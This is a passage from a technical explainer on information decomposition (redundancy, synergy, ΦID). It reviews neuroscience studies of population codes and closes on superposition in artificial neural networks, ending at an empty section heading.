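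In an example from Williams and Beer, all three definitions differ. In terms of neurons, there are three equally likely stimuli. Neither neuron fires for the first, only neuron 2 fires for the second, and only neuron 1 fires for the third. The table lists redundant information, unique information in each source, and synergistic information, in bits:

| Pair | I_min | MMI | Bertschinger and colleagues |
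|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling pair | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| AND gate | 0.31, 0, 0.5 | 0.31, 0, 0.5 | 0.31, 0, 0.5 |
| Two neurons, each 90% correct | 0.53, 0, 0.21 | 0.53, 0, 0.21 | 0.53, 0, 0.21 |
| Three stimuli | 0.58, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.92, 0, 0.67 | 0.25, 0.67, 0 |
| Two-bit copy | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

I_min and MMI do not distinguish the two-bit copy from the cancelling pair, although the units in the cancelling pair both hold A and the units in the copy have nothing in common. MMI cannot distinguish them because it depends only on the three measured amounts, which are 2, 1 and 1 in both cases. By either definition, a neuron that perfectly indicates which of two colours is present and a neuron that does the same for two shapes would share a redundant bit.

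*Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) calls this the "two-bit copy problem" and gives the standard criticism that I_min does not require the sources to hold the *same* information. In *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) proposed an additional requirement, the *identity axiom*, under which the redundancy of two sources should equal their mutual information when the target is a copy of them. Independent sources would then have zero redundancy. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure satisfies this axiom, which is itself open to dispute. *On extractable shared information* (2017) mentions a game-theoretic argument that independent variables can share some information even about their own copy, but also reports that a whole bit is too much.

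Bertschinger and colleagues' measure also has a limitation: whenever the target fully determines one of the sources, only one *Q* is possible and synergy is zero. Two noiseless neurons can therefore never be synergistic about the stimulus that drives them, whatever code they use, though they can be synergistic about a less detailed variable, such as whether exactly one of a light and a tone is on.

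### The case for MMI

MMI is well justified when the variables are jointly Gaussian, meaning that each is bell-shaped and they are related linearly. In *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, Barrett (2014) considered every definition in which redundant and unique information depend only on how each source relates to the target, including I_min and Bertschinger and colleagues' measure. He proved that they all reduce to MMI for Gaussian variables and a one-dimensional target, because one can always construct a *Q* in which the weaker source is a noisier version of the stronger one and so adds no further information about the target.

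Suppose two sources each have a correlation of 0.5 with the target and none with each other. Knowing one source removes a quarter of the target's variance, and knowing both removes half. Information depends on the logarithm of the remaining variance, so the first reduction, from 1 to 0.75, gives 0.21 bits and the second, from 0.75 to 0.5, gives 0.29. Under MMI, the redundancy is 0.21 bits and the synergy is 0.29 bits, although the sources are unrelated and their contributions add up. Barrett attributes the positive net synergy to the logarithm and notes that it would be zero if information were measured by the variance removed.

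His proof does not extend to targets with more than one dimension, such as a stimulus that varies in both colour and shape. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe MMI as canonical for Gaussian variables and as an upper bound on redundancy otherwise. Because synergy is redundancy plus net synergy, MMI overstates both by the same amount wherever it overstates either. (This matters in practice, because research on language models has used it.)

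At the other extreme, Bertschinger and colleagues proved that their measure gives the least redundancy and the least synergy of any non-negative measure that shares their assumption about the sources' relations to the target. Calculating both measures therefore gives the range within which all such measures must fall. For the AND gate the two measures agree, and for the two-bit copy the range runs from zero to one bit.

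### Requirements that conflict

A better definition might seem to be only a matter of time, but several proofs show that some reasonable requirements cannot all hold.

Rauh and colleagues used two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or as three sources, with all three together as the target. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target contains only two bits of information. Each source provides one bit about the target, which makes three bits in total, so some of the sources must share information. Yet any two sources are independent and together amount to a copy of the target, so the identity axiom implies that no two share any information about it. The equations can then be satisfied only if some part of the decomposition is negative. With three or more sources, the identity axiom therefore conflicts with the requirement that every part be non-negative.

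Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, found a conflict that does not involve the identity axiom and already arises with two sources. They took three properties of ordinary mutual information and required them of a PID:

- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- Redundancy obeys a chain rule: redundancy about a target with two components equals redundancy about the first component plus redundancy about the second once the first is known.

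Suppose again that the sources are two independent fair bits, and that the target consists of the first source and the exclusive-or of both. The chain rule gives different totals for the shared information depending on the order of the target's components, although that order is only a matter of labelling. If the first source comes first, the sources share no information about it, because the second source carries none. Once the first source is known, it can add nothing about the exclusive-or, so the sources again share none, and the total is zero. If the exclusive-or comes first, the sources share no information about it, because neither carries any alone. Once the exclusive-or is known, each source determines the remaining component, so they share one bit, and the total is one bit.

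A measure can satisfy any two of the three properties. I_min keeps the first two and gives up the chain rule, while other measures keep the chain rule and allow negative parts. Bertschinger and colleagues' measure also lacks the chain rule, so enlarging the target can make redundancy disappear. For example, the inputs of the AND gate share 0.311 bits about its output but, by the identity axiom, share no information about the output and inputs together. A redundancy figure therefore applies only to the exact target the researcher chose.

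Researchers draw different conclusions from these proofs. Matthias and colleagues compare them to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no ranked voting system can meet a certain set of reasonable conditions, and value them for ruling out impossible goals. In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), Lyu, Clark and Raviv give an explicit formula for two sources that satisfies a list of axioms without the chain rule. But they also prove that with more than three sources, no decomposition built on Williams and Beer's scheme can be consistent for every subset of sources, and they propose measures that abandon the scheme. Riedl and Rosas think that no definition is best everywhere and that the choice should depend on the data and the problem. That is reasonable, but it gives researchers a lot of freedom, so a finding deserves more trust if it holds under two very different definitions.

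### More than two sources

With three sources, some information might be available from source 1 alone, and also from sources 2 and 3 together, but not from either of those two alone. It is unique, redundant and synergistic all at once. A PID has a separate term for every possible pattern of this kind, and the number of terms grows far faster than the number of equations:

| Sources | Equations | Terms |
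|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |

With eight sources, there are more than 5 × 10²² terms. Riedl and Rosas regard the full calculation as intractable for six or more sources, so researchers need a shortcut for any realistic population.

The most direct way to apply partial information decomposition (PID) to a population is to calculate a two-source PID for every pair of units and average the results. A thousand units have 499,500 pairs, which is manageable. But this method can miss a code completely. If the target is 1 whenever an odd number of three random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, the three bits together determine it, but no pair provides any information about it. The method can also count the same information repeatedly. For example, if the target *T* and an independent random number *r* are each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, three units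 could hold *r*, *r* + *T* and *r* + 2*T*, with sums wrapping around so that 3 becomes 0. Any two units determine the target, though a single unit provides no information about it. Each of the three pairs therefore has 1.58 bits of synergy, but all three provide the same information.

The *O-information* is a single number for a whole group of *n* variables, none of which has to be the target:

$$\Omega=(n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[H(X_i)-H(X_{-i})\right]$$

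Here *X*₋ᵢ stands for all the variables except the *i*th. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy dominates. Four copies of one fair bit give +2. Four bits that are random except that an even number of them must be 1 give −2. *Interaction information*, an older extension of net synergy, can't distinguish these cases, because Williams and Beer showed that it equals +1 in both. Riedl and Rosas point out that O-information still measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy. For two sources and a target, it is net synergy with the sign reversed, so it is zero for the cancelling pair.

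Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, looked for properties of a PID that do not depend on how anyone defines redundancy. They compare their approach to statistical physics, which can determine the average energy of a gas without following each particle. One of their quantities is the *average degree of redundancy*, the average number of single sources from which a piece of the information is available:

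$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;T)}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;T)}$$

The formula works because a piece of information that is available from three single sources appears in three of the terms in the sum. The other quantity, the *average degree of vulnerability*, is the average number of sources that are indispensable for a piece of information:

$$\bar v=\frac{\sum_i I(X_i;T\mid X_{-i})}{I(X_1,\dots,X_n;T)}$$

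Each term in this sum is what would be lost if one source failed and all the others remained. Four cases with three sources show how the two averages differ:

| Three sources | Degree of redundancy | Degree of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| All copy a one-bit target | 3 | 0 |
| Each holds a different bit of a three-bit target | 1 | 1 |
| All three are needed to tell odd from even | 0 | 3 |
| Any two reveal the target | 0 | 0 |

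The vault code in the last row is synergistic, since no single source gives any information about the target, but also robust, since the target can still be recovered after losing any one source. This combination is impossible with only two sources, because losing one leaves a single source, which gives no information on its own.

When net synergy is extended to many sources by subtracting all the single-source amounts from the joint amount, each extra copy of redundant information also lowers the total, which can hide synergy. Suppose five units all hold the first bit of a three-bit target, and the other two bits are available only from combinations of units. The copied bit contributes −4 and each synergistic bit +1, so the total is −2, although two thirds of the information is synergistic.

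Gutknecht and colleagues' averages require only about two information estimates per source, whereas a full PID requires thousands of terms. But one of those estimates is of the joint information of the whole population, which takes a lot of data. And because the averages don't depend on a definition of redundancy, they can't settle cases where the definitions disagree. Both averages equal 1 for the cancelling pair and for the two-bit copy.

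### Sixteen terms for a changing system

A PID has one target, but in a system that changes over time every unit is both a source and a target. The present activity of two neurons helps to predict the next activity of both. *Integrated information decomposition* (ΦID), which Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) set out in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, therefore classifies information twice, by how the two units hold it now and by how they will hold it at the next moment. Four possibilities at each moment make 16 terms, which Mediano and colleagues group into six kinds:

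| Now | Next: redundant | Next: unique to 1 | Next: unique to 2 | Next: synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Storage | Erasure | Erasure | Upward causation |
| Unique to 1 | Copy | Storage | Transfer | Upward causation |
| Unique to 2 | Copy | Transfer | Storage | Upward causation |
| Synergistic | Downward causation | Downward causation | Downward causation | Storage |

Despite the label "causation", the terms describe how well the present predicts the future. An outside influence on both units could produce them without either unit affecting the other.

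Mediano and colleagues illustrate ΦID with three systems of two binary units. In the first, unit 2's next value copies unit 1's present value. In the second, unit 1's next value is the exclusive-or of both present values. In the third, the two next values match if the present values match and differ otherwise. Everything else is random. A common measure of integrated information starts with the information that the whole system's present state provides about its future, then subtracts the information that each unit's present state provides about its own future. This measure equals one bit for all three systems, but ΦID assigns that bit to transfer in the first, to downward causation in the second and to synergistic storage in the third.

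The same measure of integration can also be negative. If two units always hold the same bit and keep it, the system carries one bit forward, but the subtraction removes it twice, leaving −1. In ΦID the bit appears once, as redundant storage. Other established measures are also sums of ΦID terms. *Transfer entropy*, for example, is how much one unit's present improves the prediction of a second unit's future once the second unit's present is known. Transfer entropy from unit 1 to unit 2 mixes transfer and copying with two kinds of downward causation. *DIPHINE* (2026), which presents a neural-network method for estimating the 16 terms, lists transfer entropy among several measures that ΦID can recover as sums of these terms.

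*Beyond integrated information* (2019), an earlier account of the method, explains that finding the 16 unknowns takes 16 equations. Nine come from the mutual information between the present of unit 1, unit 2 or both and the future of unit 1, unit 2 or both. Six come from ordinary PIDs, which require a definition of redundancy. The last comes from a definition of *double redundancy*, information that is redundant in both the present and the future. Mediano and colleagues leave these definitions open, so the disagreements about PID also apply to ΦID.

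The choice can change the result completely. Suppose two units never interact and each keeps its own random bit. The natural description is two bits of storage, one unique to each unit. If we use MMI for every ordinary redundancy and define double redundancy as the smallest of the four amounts of information that one unit's present gives about one unit's future, double redundancy is zero here. The equations then give the expected two bits of unique storage, but also two bits of synergistic storage. Six other terms, four of them −1 bit each, bring the total back to two bits. This is the two-bit copy problem again, because the joint future of the two units is a copy of two independent bits. Gaussian variables don't avoid it, since the joint future of two units has two dimensions and Barrett's proof covers only one-dimensional targets.

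## What have the measures found in brains?

Researchers have measured synergy and redundancy at scales from pairs of neurons to the whole human brain. The retina is convenient to study because it stays alive in a dish for hours. Experimenters can project the same film onto it repeatedly while electrodes record its *ganglion cells*, the neurons whose fibres carry visual signals to the brain.

### Small overlaps that add up

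In *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina* (2005), Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues showed 12 short films, mostly of woodland, to four salamander retinas and measured how much information 1,838 pairs of ganglion cells conveyed about the films. They divided each pair's net redundancy (net synergy with the sign reversed) by the information in the less informative cell. At 100%, the less informative cell adds no information to what the other conveys.

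Most pairs of cells were nearly independent, even when close together. Some neighbouring pairs were about 50% redundant, and a few pairs were redundant at distances of up to half a millimetre. The largest synergy was below 5%, and sampling error could explain almost all of the synergy measured.

But each cell has many neighbours. Puchalla and colleagues estimated that a typical cell has significant redundancy with about 114 others, and that its information appears about 11 times among them. The figure was almost the same for a flickering checkerboard, in which neighbouring squares are unrelated. The overlap therefore comes mainly from what the cells respond to and much less from the regularity of natural scenes.

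In the earlier population of a hundred neurons with one bit in common, by the same calculation, each neuron's information would appear 19.8 times among the others. Yet only the shared bit is copied, and the population still carries 401 of a possible 500 bits. The calculation therefore doesn't show that the brain could manage with a tenth of the cells.

### Spikes and silence

Net synergy is also an average over everything a pair of cells can do, and this can hide large effects. Suppose a film has eight moments of equal length. Cell A always fires at moments 1 and 2, and cell B at moments 2 and 3. A spike from either cell narrows the eight moments to two, which gives two bits. Silence from either cell leaves six, which gives 0.42 bits. The table compares each joint pattern with its two parts:

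| Pattern | Moments | Bits in the pattern | Sum of its parts | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Only A fires | 1 | 3 | 2.42 | +0.58 |
| Only B fires | 3 | 3 | 2.42 | +0.58 |
| Neither fires | 4 to 8 | 0.68 | 0.83 | −0.15 |

The average synergy of the patterns, weighted by how often each occurs, is −0.07 bits. This is the pair's net synergy, and it makes the cells look almost independent, although one pattern is strongly redundant and two are synergistic. The cells have no noise, and so no noise correlations. Without noise correlations, a single pattern can still be synergistic, but the pair's net synergy cannot be positive.

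Real ganglion cells behave much like this. In *Synergy from Silence in a Combinatorial Neural Code*, Schneidman, Puchalla and colleagues (2011) studied 369 salamander cells and 61 guinea pig cells, using the formula that Brenner and colleagues had used in flies. When salamander retinas watched natural films, a single spike carried 3.6 bits on average, and two spikes from different cells within 10 milliseconds of each other carried 5.3. For cells less than 200 micrometres apart, the synchronous pair carried 1.1 bits less than the sum of what the two spikes carried separately. In guinea pigs the shortfall was 0.4 bits.

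A spike from one cell combined with silence from another was often synergistic. With three silent neighbours, the synergy averaged 0.50 bits in salamanders and 0.23 in guinea pigs, and it sometimes exceeded two bits. Silence alone conveyed very little information, less than a tenth of a bit when a salamander cell stayed quiet for 100 milliseconds.

The second cell's silence helps because it rules out some of the events that could have made the first cell fire. This works best when the cells are similar but not identical. If they are nearly identical, selecting for the second cell's silence removes the first cell's spikes regardless of what caused them. If one responds to light coming on and the other to light going off, the silence usually rules out nothing. A simple model of cells with overlapping preferences and no noise correlations gave the same results, so this synergy doesn't require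 a special mechanism in the retina.

Later neurons might be able to use the combination of a spike from one ganglion cell and silence from another. Schneidman and colleagues counted a cell as silent if it did not fire within 50 milliseconds of the other cell's spike, about as long as an inhibitory input suppresses a neuron. A neuron excited by one ganglion cell and inhibited by the other would respond to exactly this combination. Recordings from an isolated retina cannot show whether the brain contains neurons wired this way.

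### From the ear to the auditory cortex

In *Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes*, Buck, Dupont and colleagues (2025) compared successive stages of the auditory pathway. They played two randomly gliding tones to ten awake mice and recorded 3,094 neurons in the midbrain, the thalamus and the primary auditory cortex. For the auditory nerve they used 1,709 simulated fibres.

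To measure what a neuron conveyed, the team reconstructed each piece of sound by averaging the 100 pieces that had produced the most similar responses, then correlated the result with the real sound. A pair of neurons was synergistic if its reconstruction was better than the one from its better member alone. When the team counted spikes over 100 milliseconds, synergy rose steeply from the nerve to the cortex, while redundancy fell between the nerve and the thalamus. When they used the exact timing of spikes, synergy fell slightly along the same path and redundancy had no clear trend. As in the retina, a spike from one neuron could be synergistic with silence from another.

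This definition of synergy is broad, because it includes any improvement from adding a second neuron, even from averaging out noise. It may also exaggerate the trend. Averaging two reconstructions with independent errors can improve the correlation by up to 41% if both are poor, but hardly at all if both are nearly perfect. Single neurons became steadily worse at reconstructing the sound on the way to the cortex, so a second neuron could improve the reconstruction more there.

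Koçillari, Celotto and colleagues (2023) related redundancy and synergy to behaviour in *Behavioural relevance of redundant and synergistic stimulus information between functionally connected neurons*. Mice had to lick a spout after a low tone and hold still after a high one. The team selected 240 neurons from recordings of about 2,800 in the primary auditory cortex, keeping those whose activity carried choice-relevant information about the tone. They then applied PID to pairs of these neurons, using Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, with the tone's category (low or high) as the target.

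They singled out 85 pairs with a *Granger-causal* link, meaning that the past activity of one neuron improved predictions of the other. These pairs were slightly more redundant than unlinked ones. The difference between correct and incorrect trials was much larger:

| Linked pairs, in bits | Correct trials | Incorrect trials |
|---|---|---|
| Joint information about the tone | 0.402 | 0.123 |
| Redundancy | 0.121 | 0.012 |
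| Synergy | 0.093 | 0.053 |

Both kinds of information were lower when the mice made mistakes, but redundancy fell about tenfold and synergy by less than half. Net synergy alone, which changed from negative to positive, would not have revealed that synergy had fallen. A classifier that knew only what share of a pair's information was redundant could tell whether the figures came from correct or incorrect trials 88% of the time. With the synergistic share it managed 68%, and adding that share to redundancy gave no improvement. (The classifier sorted averages over many trials, so this does not mean that redundancy can forecast a mouse's next choice.)

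Koçillari and colleagues measured redundancy as a share of the joint information, to allow for the lower information on incorrect trials, but this share also depends on how reliable the neurons are. For two neurons that are each right on 90% of trials and have independent noise, redundancy makes up 72% of the joint information. If each is right on only 60% of trials, it makes up 51%, even though the relation between the neurons is the same. Some of the drop in redundancy on incorrect trials may therefore have occurred only because each neuron responded less reliably to the tone.

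Larger-scale signals from the auditory cortex can be synergistic too. In *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic*, Gelens, Äijälä and colleagues (2024) recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain in five marmosets as they heard sequences of tones that occasionally broke a pattern. They measured the net synergy between signals about whether a tone was expected or a surprise. Early and late activity within the auditory cortex were synergistic, and so were signals from the auditory and frontal cortex. There was also redundancy, mainly between signals close together in time.

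Some of the synergy involved late activity that carried no information about the tone by itself. This synergy could come from shared noise, which a decoder can use the late activity to remove. Gelens and colleagues acknowledge that changes in arousal could produce such synergy, but they think its timing is too precise for slow changes to explain all of it. They favour feedback between areas as the explanation. In their simulation of the cortex, synergy between the auditory and frontal regions disappeared when they cut the feedback and recurrent connections, and also when they connected only neighbouring areas. Nobody has yet tried the corresponding experiment in an animal.

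### Outputs, drift and distance

Neurons can influence a later area only if their signals reach it, so Safaai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Specialized structure of neural population codes in parietal cortex outputs*, asked whether neurons that send their fibres to the same area form a special code. They labelled neurons in the mouse posterior parietal cortex by destination and recorded them during a task in which the mice compared a remembered cue with a new one. Neurons with the same destination were more strongly correlated than others. These correlations limited information in some pairs and enhanced it in others, and their arrangement increased the information the whole group carried. This arrangement was absent in neighbouring neurons with unidentified destinations and when the mice chose wrongly.

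Redundancy is also associated with stability in what neurons respond to. In *representational drift*, many neurons gradually change what they respond to over days or weeks, even though the animal's behaviour stays the same. Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026), in *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, reanalysed recordings of 617 parietal neurons from mice running through a virtual maze and 1,053 neurons from the visual cortex of mice watching gratings and a film. The targets were the mouse's position or heading in the maze, the angle of the grating and the moment in the film. For each neuron, they averaged its redundancy and synergy with all the others, again using Bertschinger and colleagues' measure.

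A neuron's average redundancy was usually the best predictor of how stable its tuning would be, and the amount of information the neuron carried by itself added little. For heading, though, the two were about equally useful. Among neurons with similar redundancy, those with more synergy tended to drift more. Across all neurons, however, those with more synergy were more stable, because strongly tuned neurons tend to score highly on all three measures. Such closely related predictors are hard to separate statistically, and the negative effect of synergy is less certain than the positive effect of redundancy.

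Heiney and colleagues suggest that connections between redundant neurons may keep their tuning stable, or that these neurons respond to features that matter in many tasks. We can't tell from the recordings which explanation is right.

In *Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality*, Rajpal, Stefens and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of target, the neurons' own future state. They recorded thousands of neurons across several millimetres of visual cortex in eight mice and classified each neuron as active or quiet in every frame. Five recordings came from mice watching moving gratings and five from mice without a changing stimulus. The team measured how well the present state of a pair of neurons predicts the pair's state about an eighth of a second later. They divided this information with the MMI definition and compared the results with those of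 random pairs that had the same total information.

Redundancy was stronger than synergy and declined slightly more slowly with distance. On the team's scale, a quantity that did not decline between 100 and 1,500 micrometres would score 1,400 micrometres. Redundancy scored 1,278 and synergy 1,230. Visual stimulation raised synergy's score by 57 micrometres but did not significantly change redundancy's.

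"Mediates" is too strong. The increase was about 5% in a comparison of ten recordings, and the team did not alter synergy to test whether the long-range correlations would weaken. They also note that the mice may have been more alert during stimulation, which could have lengthened the correlations by itself.

### The human brain's "synergistic core"

The best-known result concerns whole brains. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) studied people at rest using functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. They used ΦID to divide the information that pairs of brain regions carry about their own future into redundant and synergistic parts.

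Redundancy was strongest among sensory and motor regions, which are closely connected anatomically. Synergy was strongest among the association regions, which combine information from several senses and from memory. Maps from many earlier imaging experiments linked the synergistic regions to complex cognition. According to *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, the proportion of synergy was higher in humans than in macaques, while the proportion of redundancy was about the same.

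Synergy here means that two regions' joint activity predicts their next state in a way that neither region's activity does alone. Unlike in the retinal work, there is no stimulus, so a synergistic pair of regions need not represent anything about the world together. Each region's signal also averages over huge numbers of neurons and several seconds, so it may not show synergy between the neurons inside a region, and synergy between regions need not come from synergy between neurons. Gelens and colleagues defend their own method on similar grounds, arguing that synergy about a tone the experimenter controls is easier to interpret.

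A calculation shows what the measure can respond to. Let two regions have Gaussian signals. Each region's next value depends only on its own present value and on noise, so neither influences the other, but the noise may be correlated. If we use MMI in the way described at the end of the last section, the terms for redundant and synergistic storage, in bits, are:

| Correlation between the regions | Correlation of each region with its own next value | Redundant storage | Synergistic storage |
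|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 2.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 1.63 |

Slower signals increase the synergy, even between unrelated regions, and stronger correlations turn some of that synergy into redundancy. A map with redundant sensory regions and synergistic association regions could therefore appear if activity were more strongly correlated in sensory regions or changed more slowly in association regions. Either would be a real difference between regions, but simpler measures could detect it, and it would not show that association regions combine information in a special way. The comparison between species has the same weakness, because slower or less noisy signals in the human recordings could raise the proportion of synergy.

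None of this proves the pattern wrong, but its link to cognition rests on where in the brain the synergy was found. Luppi and colleagues measured synergy in people at rest and took the evidence about mental tasks from other experiments. In *The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?* (2020), the blogger Neuroskeptic picked out an early draft's "bold claim" that "synergistic interactions are the fundamental drivers of complex human cognition". In the published version, Luppi and colleagues more cautiously describe these interactions as supporting complex cognition.

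### Does redundancy dominate near the senses?

Several of these studies seem to support one rule, that redundancy dominates near the senses and synergy further in. They differ so much in what they measured that agreement between them would be impressive:

| Study | Signal | Information about | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puchalla and colleagues | Retinal neurons, salamander | Film | Net synergy | Weak redundancy |
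| Buck and colleagues | Neurons from midbrain to cortex, mouse | Sound | Quality of reconstruction | Synergy rises towards the cortex for spike counts |
| Koçillari and colleagues | Auditory cortex neurons, mouse | Low or high tone | PID (Bertschinger and colleagues) | Slightly more redundancy on correct trials, more synergy on incorrect ones |
| Gelens and colleagues | Surface electrodes, marmoset | Expected or surprising tone | Net synergy | Both, with synergy even in the auditory cortex |
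| Rajpal and colleagues | Visual cortex neurons, mouse | The pair's own future | PID (MMI) | More redundancy |
| Luppi and colleagues | Brain regions, human | The pair's own future | ΦID | Redundancy in sensory regions, synergy in association regions |

The studies agree only partly. Buck and colleagues place the primary auditory cortex at the synergistic end of the pathway, but it is a sensory region, which puts it at the redundant end of Luppi and colleagues' map. Both can be right, because each study compares a region only with the others it examined, but then "near the senses" has no fixed meaning. The rule that redundancy is found near the senses and synergy farther away also doesn't fit Gawne and Richmond's finding of redundancy without synergy in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of vision.

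The best-supported finding is that neurons near the start of a sensory pathway often carry overlapping information, because many respond to the same parts of the input. The evidence that synergy predominates in higher regions comes mostly from brain imaging, where it is least clear what the measure means.

The link between synergy and behaviour is weaker still. Of the studies described here, only those by Koçillari and colleagues and by Safaai and colleagues compared correct with incorrect choices. In the auditory cortex, redundancy distinguished correct from incorrect choices much better than synergy did. In the parietal cortex, a mixture of helpful and harmful correlations accompanied correct choices. Koçillari and colleagues suggest that synergistic information may be harder for later brain areas to decode, and that it might matter more in complex tasks than in telling a low tone from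 a high one.

To test whether an animal uses synergy, an experimenter would have to change how neurons fire together without changing each neuron's own responses. The earlier experiments in which mice detected light-triggered spikes more easily when the spikes were synchronous come close to this. But Schneidman and colleagues found synchronous firing to be mostly redundant.

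## Do artificial networks use population codes?

A researcher can read the activation of every unit in an artificial network and set it to any value, which allows many experiments that are nearly impossible in an animal. These networks clearly carry information in the joint activity of many units. It is harder to say what kind of population code they use, because people call a representation "distributed" for three different reasons.

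A network can spread one variable over many units, as the motor cortex does with the direction of a reach. A unit can also respond to several variables. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls such a unit *polysemantic* if the variables are unrelated, and notes that neuroscientists usually call this mixed selectivity. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as "this sentence is about music", that the network represents, often as a direction in its activity space. A network can represent more features than it has units, which researchers call *superposition*.

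A code can spread and mix variables without superposition. After the earlier 45° rotation, both neurons responded to colour and shape, but weighted sums still recovered each variable exactly. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers such a code distributed only in a trivial sense. Superposition has more features than units, and with three features in two units, weighted sums can no longer recover every feature exactly. The light-and-tone example was the reverse, with neuron C as a third unit for two variables.

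To represent objects in four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 units, one for each combination. A code with one unit per colour and one per shape needs eight, and anything the network learns about green also applies to green shapes that weren't in its training data. Four on/off units are enough if each object has its own arbitrary pattern, but then a weighted sum of the units can't pick out most of the colours or shapes. Olah argues that people credit distributed codes with both generalisation and compactness, although the two compete for the same space. A network can have some of each only if few features are active at a time.

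### Three features in two neurons

The smallest interesting case of superposition has three features and two neurons. Plot the neurons' activities on a plane and give the features directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each active feature adds its direction to the activity. To read a feature, multiply each neuron's activity by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and add the results. A rectifier then turns negative readings into zero. (The two activities can themselves be negative, as they can in some parts of a language model.)

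| Active features | Activity of the two neurons | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature produces a value of 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, and the rectifier sets the negative values to zero. When two features are active, they interfere and each value falls to 0.5, but the output still identifies the correct pair. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the output is the same as when none is active. Neither neuron represents a single feature. The first neuron's activity rises for feature 1 and falls for features 2 and 3, while the second's rises for feature 2, falls for feature 3 and does not change for feature 1.

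The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a neuron each and drop feature 3. Suppose each feature is independently active with probability *p*, and measure the total squared error of the output. Dropping feature 3 and always guessing its average costs *p* − *p*². The triangle costs 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. The two are equal when *p* is exactly one third:

| How often each feature is active | Error with the triangle | Error with one feature dropped |
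|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 33% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

When features are sparse, the triangle works better than dropping a feature, because a dropped feature causes an error every time it occurs, while stored features cause errors only when they occur together. This requires the rectifier. Without it, one active feature would leave an error of −0.5 on each of the other two, for a total squared error of 0.5. Dropping one of the three features and guessing zero for it gives an average squared error of only 0.33 when one feature is active.

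Researchers had speculated about superposition for some years before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn it in training. The networks had to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. A network with five features and two units stored only the two most important features when every feature was always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without a rectifier never stored more features than they had units.

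For an input with a single active feature at full strength, the error that training reduces is

$$L_1=\sum_i I_i\left(1-\text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2$$

Here *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *I*ᵢ its importance, *b*ᵢ a learned offset and ReLU the rectifier. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second measures their interference. Both sums are zero for the triangle. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, so removing the false readings requires an offset of −0.31, which also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

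As sparsity increased, the best arrangement changed abruptly. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat polygons were partly specific to their toy model, and thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. They also acknowledged that superposition is closely related to population codes in neuroscience.

The mathematics has since become more exact. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, make every feature either on or off and require only that the output be positive for the active features and zero for the others. They consider *n* features in *d* neurons, with directions that all overlap by the same amount, apart from the sign. If *n* is greater than *d* + 1, the largest number of active features that always comes through correctly is

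$$k=\left\lfloor \tfrac12\left\lceil \sqrt{\frac{d(n-1)}{n-d}}\,\right\rceil\right\rfloor$$

The brackets round the square root up and the final result down. For 50 features in 25 neurons, *k* is 3. If features far outnumber neurons, it is about half the square root of the number of neurons. (The triangle has *n* = *d* + 1 and does a little better, since any two of its three features come through.)

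This guarantee covers the worst possible combinations. If the active features are chosen at random, a code with small overlaps can nearly always handle many more of them, up to the order of *d*/log *n*. In an example with 50 features and 25 neurons, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show six active features being recovered correctly, twice the guaranteed number. The theory assumes that activity is a sparse sum of feature directions, so it can't show that real networks work this way.

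### Does a selective unit matter?

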